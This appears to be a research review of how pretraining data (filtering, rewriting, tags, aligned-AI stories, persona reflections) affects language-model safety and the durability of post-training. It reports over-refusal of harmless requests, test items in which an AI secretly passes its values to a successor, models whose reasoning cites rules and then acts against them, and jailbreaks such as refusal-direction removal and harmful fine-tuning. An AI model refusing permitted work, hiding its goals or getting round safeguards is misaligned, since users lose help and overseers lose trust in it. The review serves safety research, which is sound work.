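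A lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model suppresses only toxic text either. A model could score well by writing blandly about everything, including the minorities that Toxigen's prompts mention. The experiment had no equivalent of safe chemistry questions that resemble dangerous ones, so it can't show whether the models learned to suppress toxicity without impairing harmless discussion of the same subjects. Prediction loss on web text would reveal general damage but could easily miss damage limited to those discussions.

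Other studies confirm that removing toxic text improves a model before post-training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training corpus, which significantly reduced the models' social biases and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much without a similar fall in bias, so the drop in performance seems to come from having less data. These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, whose untreated models also became more toxic when trained on more 4chan text, and the disagreement is about the effects after post-training.

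*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, suggests that the benefits of filtering can shrink in later training. Models produced unsafe images more often as the share of unsafe training images rose, and filtering didn't noticeably reduce image quality. But models trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output for every model, including the filtered ones.

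### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that would know little about biological threats even after someone retrained it. Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

One study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

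O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of weapons indirectly, using harmless questions about hazardous biology. They set aside nearly a third of the questions because other models could guess the answers from the options alone. On the rest, where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43% and those trained on filtered data scored 34% to 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though filtering didn't reduce their general abilities.

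They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology. Circuit breaking apparently stops a model from using knowledge it still has, whereas filtering keeps it from learning most of that knowledge.

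*DETER* (2026) reports a far quicker recovery. A model trained without medical text predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model after reading only about 100,000 tokens of them. The two results may differ because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas an exam question requires a particular fact. *DETER* also tested suppression, which keeps the text that filtering removes but trains the model away from predicting it. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, so the model that had seen the unwanted text was more resistant in that experiment.

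Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could therefore restore much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

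### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn their models into assistants, so they couldn't test whether a filtered model can learn to refuse questions about the subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, removing it from the pretraining data while trying to keep biology.

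They compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens, since a document about something else can contain a few medical phrases. They filtered tokens in two ways: loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology. It also became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

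Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned chat versions of these models to refuse consumer health questions and carry out ordinary instructions. They tested them on new examples of both:

- The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions.
- The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also left ordinary instructions alone.
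- The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

So a filtered model can learn to refuse in the removed domain, sometimes more easily than a model that knows the subject, but this depends heavily on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to recognise unfamiliar text. A model that has hardly trained on medical tokens can refuse whenever they appear, without understanding medicine. Document filtering may have worked badly because it left medical phrases scattered through other documents, which would make the phrases less distinctive, but the experiment didn't test this.

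Unfamiliarity would be much less useful for recognising toxicity. An insult often consists of words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so the words themselves are not unfamiliar. This is how Rathi and Radford reconcile their result with those of Longpre and Li.

They also found a limit to filtering: it made topics within medicine harder to tell apart. Probes on the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Those probes could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

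The chemistry developer needs one of those inner distinctions. If a filter removed everything about hazardous chemicals, the assistant might easily learn to refuse the whole subject, including questions about safe storage. If it removed only recipes for toxic gas, a request for one would still be familiar, because a question like "How do I make toxic gas from cleaning products?" contains only common words. The assistant has to decide whether to refuse that request before it writes any of the recipe.

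### Keeping the subject but changing the text

A developer can also keep harmful subjects in the data and change how the text presents them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite mildly and moderately harmful pages to explain the risks or the history behind them. The model turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into short moral lessons.

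They used these texts to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. After this, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on school maths. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
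|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags, also used when generating | about 8% |

The tags are special tokens that Maini and colleagues inserted at random places in harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict them near harmful content. When writing a reply, the model generates several continuations in parallel and discards the half most likely to lead to a tag. Adding tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%, so the method seems to have needed tags in pretraining to keep working after the maths training.

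The second row of the table is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that a model can become harder to make safe if it reads only safe text. But the other rows suggest that a model may not need the raw text. Training on rewritten pages led to a lower rate than training on unfiltered ones, so reading about harm with an explanation may teach the distinction better than reading examples of it.

The comparison is not a clean test of that idea, because the added texts could have helped by showing good behaviour even if they did not improve the model's understanding of harm. The refusals and moral lessons resemble post-training data moved to an earlier stage, and the language model that wrote them had already had safety training.

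Sam and colleagues, whose team shares several members with the first, later found that models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe before any instruction tuning. Early safety data also helped probes more when the harmful text was tagged. In a more independent check, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered model withstood harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

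Explanations and labels can work in other forms too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to pretraining, and the rate at which a base model completed harmful prompts fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second version. Lu and colleagues found that a single pass through their 219 million tokens of safety critiques preserved nearly as much refusal on two benchmarks as 500 million tokens with repetition. Li and colleagues found labels alone less reliable. Marking each training text with its toxicity and then asking for non-toxic text halved the clean model's score on Toxigen but hardly changed its score on Real Toxicity Prompts.

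Rewriting without explanation has had mixed results. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote toxic text while keeping its meaning, and models trained on the result were much less toxic and almost as capable. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, however, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias much less than deleting them did, possibly because the language model that rewrote them introduced its own biases.

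There is little evidence on how selectively these models refuse. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics and found no increase in refusals. However, *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples of their released model refusing harmless requests. It refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and it refused to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it avoided anything to do with children's products. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but a model would make this kind of mistake if it had learned which subjects are sensitive without learning what makes a request harmful.

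### Removing a fact and teaching a distinction

O'Brien and colleagues propose a reason why filtering works for hazardous biology but not for toxicity. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't require such specific information, and a model can acquire it from almost any text about people. The researchers also suggest that seeing bad examples helps only with such tendencies.

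The explanation fits the results so far. It would also account for the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that the effects of filtering text about AI largely disappear after post-training. But the supporting studies differ in model size, filter quality and what they measured, as well as in whether they removed knowledge or a tendency. A better test would remove each kind of text from the same corpus, give the resulting models the same post-training, and measure their refusals on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

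If the explanation is right, a developer should ideally want the base model to have no usable representation of dangerous knowledge. The developer should also want it to represent the distinction between harmful and harmless requests as a direction that is easy to read and separate from other directions, which probably requires examples or descriptions of both kinds of request.

Removing knowledge can also make refusal easier to get right. An assistant that doesn't know how to make a nerve agent does less damage if it fails to refuse a request for instructions. The developer can then set a higher threshold for refusing, so the assistant rejects fewer harmless questions. A developer who keeps control of the model could still serve researchers who need the removed information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users' assistants retrieve it from a database, while Rathi and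 Radford suggest reserving an unfiltered model for such users.

Removing harmful text from pretraining works less well when the same fact is both dangerous and protective. To say which cleaning products a family should store apart, an assistant has to know which ones produce toxic gas when mixed. A model without that knowledge might also give a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. For household chemicals, the developer therefore has to leave the knowledge in and rely on the model to tell a worried parent from a poisoner, which it can do only to the extent that their questions differ.

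## Does putting alignment data into pretraining change the result?

A developer who has to leave knowledge of household chemicals in the pretraining data can still add text that shows how an assistant should handle that knowledge. Researchers call this alignment pretraining. It might change what a base model tends to do, make a distinction easier to read from its activations, or make the results of post-training last longer. Most experiments have measured the model's tendencies or the durability of post-training, so there is much less evidence on whether distinctions become easier to read.

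### Marking text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used feedback throughout pretraining instead of only afterwards. They trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information, or write Python in a standard style. The "human preferences" came from automatic scorers, which rated every sentence or line of code.

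Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other segment, and the model learns to predict both the markers and the text. To get good text from the finished model, the developer supplies the "good" marker. The model still trains on offensive text, but it has to learn how the two kinds of text differ to predict what follows each marker.

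Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well on general tests as one trained normally. Filtering out the low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

Korbak and colleagues also took normally trained models and switched them to conditional training for the last half or the last tenth of the data. On personal information, where lower scores are better, these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, while the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013. But that model had also read two or ten times more marked text than the others, so the comparison doesn't show that early feedback is better than the same amount of late feedback.

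The model can learn from the markers only the difference that the scorer detects. If the scorer reacts to alarming words, it will mark a warning about mixing cleaning products as bad, and the model will learn to group the warning with instructions for making toxic gas from them.

### Text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* varied how the training text portrays AI. Web text contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A base model playing an AI assistant might draw on these stories, as the persona selection model would predict.

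The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. They trained the first model on unfiltered text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action, and in the other's they chose an aligned one.

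The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or secretly share the current model's values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the researchers had held out when generating the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had all been through the same SFT and DPO, and were instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

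| Pretraining data | Base, main questions | Base, held-out questions | Post-trained, main | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect. The effect carried over to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training, but scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The other base models' scores are harder to interpret, because a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, which could come from weak preferences as easily as from bad ones.

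The kind of text also mattered. Midtraining on classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion worked much less well than midtraining on the documents about specific situations. The researchers suggest this could be because many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or because the other documents resembled the test more closely. The held-out questions only partly rule out the second explanation, since they came from a different source but covered many of the same risks.

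These multiple-choice questions measure what a model tends to pick. The researchers didn't probe the models' activations, so the results don't show that aligned and misaligned actions became easier to separate. The test also had no equivalent of safe chemistry questions, such as cases where an AI system would be right to acquire resources or act on its own judgement. A model that always picked the more deferential option would score very well without having learned when deference is appropriate. The researchers also report that alignment pretraining failed to reduce emergent misalignment, so it apparently didn't stop a narrow fault from spreading to other behaviour.

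### Why did misaligned examples help?

After post-training, the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues argued about toxic text. They also trained versions that read the synthetic documents only in midtraining or only in a final stage of one billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total. The next table gives results for the main questions, with no system prompt for the post-trained models.

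| Synthetic examples | When the model read them | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 35% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned | Final stage only | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned | Final stage only | 1% | 15% |

Post-training had a larger effect on all three models trained on misaligned examples than on the baseline. It lowered their misalignment rates by 23 to 28 points, compared with only 10 points for the baseline. The model given misaligned examples late still finished worse than the baseline, which seems to count against the explanation, but all three models had started post-training with much higher rates.

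Models that start with higher rates can drop more, so some of this difference may only reflect where they started. The held-out questions give a fairer comparison, because the baseline and the model with misaligned examples throughout both started at 40% on them. The same post-training brought the baseline down to 29% and the other model down to 19%. We would expect this if the documents had taught the model the difference between the two kinds of action and post-training then used it. The documents were well suited to teaching that difference, because each one also explained why the AI had rejected the other option.

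There are reasons to doubt this result. Each mixture had only one training run, and the model trained on synthetic documents throughout saw over ten times as many as the models given them only late in training. That model's misalignment rate also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, so post-training targeted deception and power-seeking only indirectly, if at all.

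Askin and colleagues found the opposite effect in their artificial data, where more misaligned pretraining data made a later fault on a hard task spread further. They suggest that the model needed those examples to build the representations that let the fault generalise. Both results could arise because a base model that represents misbehaviour well is easier to train either away from it or into it.

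### Adding the assistant's comments to the text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments from the assistant to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had a language model write the comments in light of it. Each comment is a first-person reflection, 53 tokens long on average, placed at a random point in the document after a marker that shows the assistant is speaking. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was a random sample of harmless text, so the assistant didn't learn to comment only on harmful text.

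The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in midtraining, some at both stages and some at neither. All then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered in the same voice as the reflections. Comparing models trained with and without the reflections therefore shows what the reflections added beyond the effect of post-training.

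The models trained on reflections from the start followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas that the training data hadn't targeted, they also chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without reflections. When values conflicted, they tended to put truthfulness and justice first, whereas the other models put learning and creativity first. All the models trained on reflections were also harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests.

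The advantage in the dilemmas depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, in which post-training links the assistant to the character from pretraining. Most of that advantage disappeared when the SFT data used the original replies to the same prompts. So the base model could have learned the values without the assistant acting on them.

A further experiment tested whether the assistant could use content it had learned only in pretraining. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did. This shows that some content carried over from pretraining, but the second model had never seen those articles, so it had little chance of citing them.

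Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. That conclusion seems too strong, because their post-training was a single round of SFT, without DPO or RL. They also measured values by the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers, since models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

Some of their smaller experiments are relevant to selectivity. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, reflections on both harmful and harmless documents worked better than reflections on only one kind, which is some support for giving a model contrasting examples. Writing the reflections in the third person removed nearly all of the improvement in how well the models followed the constitution. The models refused 14% to 17% of harmless requests that looked harmful, regardless of the reflections' design.

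Maini and colleagues' released safety-pretrained model refused 33% of these requests. When Minder and colleagues applied their own SFT to its base model, the refusal rate fell to 17%. About half of the over-refusal therefore came from the original post-training rather than the pretraining data, although the new version was also easier to jailbreak.

A clearer representation of harm might also make a model easier to jailbreak. When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each model's activations, all the models became easy to jailbreak, and the ones with reflections lost the most resistance. They suggest that these models may represent harm more sharply, which would make that representation easier for an attacker to find and remove, but they didn't test this with probes. The models with early reflections still led on the constitution and the dilemmas after the removal, so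 those choices must depend at least partly on something other than the refusal direction.

### When should the data go in?

*Alignment Pretraining* concludes that adding aligned examples in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training, gives most of the benefit. With the system prompt, this lowered the misalignment rate from 34% to 14%, about four fifths of the improvement from adding the examples throughout. Without the system prompt, it gave only about half the improvement. Adding the same 500 million synthetic tokens in the short final stage did better, and with the system prompt it matched the model trained on ten times as many from the start. Developers can therefore try such data on an existing base model.

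Sam and colleagues found more support for introducing alignment data early, but only on some measures. Introducing it earliest gave the clearest separation in probes. With ordinary text generation, however, the safest models were those that first received it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After further training on school maths, the best starting point was about 20%.

The early start did give the safest behaviour when generation used harmfulness tags to discard risky continuations, except against automatically optimised attacks, where a later start worked better even with this method. The model with the most separable representations was therefore safest only when a separate filtering step used its predictions of harm. In ordinary generation, it apparently separated harmful from safe text more clearly than the other models did, but this separation influenced its output less.

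One possible reason, according to Sam and colleagues, is that a model trained on safety data before it has learned much about language picks up shallow rules. Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, but more data didn't consistently make the models safer.

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of data more carefully. Their early and late models learned to predict the same text, and the late model even processed the annotated documents a second time. The early model still chose the risky action in dilemmas about 19 points less often, and it did 14 points better on the hardest questions about the constitution. But the late model resisted jailbreaks equally well or slightly better.

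The two studies of AI values differ on whether late data is enough, possibly because of how closely the data matches the test. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described an AI facing much the same choices as the test questions, and a model may be able to learn those choices from late data. The reflections in the other study never described the test dilemmas, so the model had to apply general values to new situations, which may take longer to learn.

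Scale may also matter. The early model led by only about 4 points on the dilemmas when it had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a small experiment could easily miss the effect.

### Early data and later forgetting

Pretraining data can also affect how well the effects of post-training survive later fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on a target dataset, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, they also included part of the target dataset in pretraining.

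When the researchers continued post-training until the models stopped improving, the amount of music data in pretraining made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the music texts. After the chemistry training, however, the models that had read more of the music data in pretraining had forgotten less of it, a difference that developers could not have seen by testing the models straight after post-training.

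Models with early exposure had also read more of the target data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model read each music text once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving texts into pretraining made the models worse at first but better after the chemistry training. The best split therefore depends on how much later training the developer expects. Most of these models had only 135 million parameters, though the pattern also appeared in models with a billion.

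To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network. As in the diagonal networks that Anguita and colleagues studied, the strength of a feature is the product of one weight from each layer, $wv$. If the task calls for a strength of $s$, and the feature's input has variance $\sigma^2$ in the training data, the weights change at rates proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,(s-wv)\,v \quad\text{for } w, \qquad \sigma^2\,(s-wv)\,w \quad\text{for } v.$$

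Both rates are zero if the input never varies in the data ($\sigma^2 = 0$). They are also zero if both weights are zero. Some features are useful for every task. Others are shared, but each task needs them at a different strength. A third group, the specialised features, varies only in the target data. The argument then has three steps:

1. Ordinary pretraining never activates the specialised features, so the network doesn't learn them. If the target data make up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, these features have variance $\alpha$ and start to grow at a rate proportional to $\alpha s$. A small share can be enough if $s$ is large.
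2. In post-training, a feature with zero weights stays at zero. A network without specialised features can fit the target data only by changing the shared features. A network that has them can use them as well.
3. The later fine-tuning data don't activate the specialised features either, so training leaves them alone. It does overwrite the shared features, and whatever the network had stored there is lost.

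The second step is an extreme case. In the networks Anguita and colleagues analysed, the weights start tiny but not zero, and fine-tuning can still learn an unused feature if the data require it. In a real model, early exposure would probably make specialised features easier to use, but post-training could still build them without that exposure.

This work measures retention, not selectivity. A model that refused every question about chemicals, even after further training, would have perfect retention. The closest result to a measure of selectivity is that post-training did less damage to the models' predictions of ordinary web text if they had read the target data early. But ordinary web text is very different from music, whereas safe chemistry questions closely resemble dangerous ones. The theory also assumes that the specialised features are inactive outside the target data, but the chemistry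 developer's main question is whether such a feature exists.

After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry lessons, the ones with early reflections still followed the constitution better than the others. But compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, 5% as many as the chemistry samples, brought the rate back to about 2%.

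### How much contrary data does it take?

In that experiment, the later training data was unrelated to the assistant's values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later data contradicts those values, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose which of several trading ships to send on a voyage. Some first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

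On decisions where the motives conflicted, the largest model trained on text about the charter followed the charter in 90% of cases, and the largest model trained on text about profit maximised profit in 92%. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the other motive. The charter model then followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit model maximised profit in 46%.

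A few examples that separate the rules can outweigh the preference left by earlier training, as with two features that always coincide. A small number of well-chosen safe questions might therefore help the chemistry developer correct a bad starting point, though a few careless refusals of safe questions in the SFT data might also undo a good one. Baines and colleagues studied only midtraining, so values a model learns from the start of pretraining might be harder to override.

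Descriptions of good behaviour also had a limited effect on compliance with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data covered five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of anyone following them.

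An ordinary conversation with the models wouldn't have revealed the change of motive. After training with the 2% of contrary examples, the charter model still knew the rules and said it preferred them to profit about as often as before. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in a different model, even without contrary examples. In its written reasoning, that model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.
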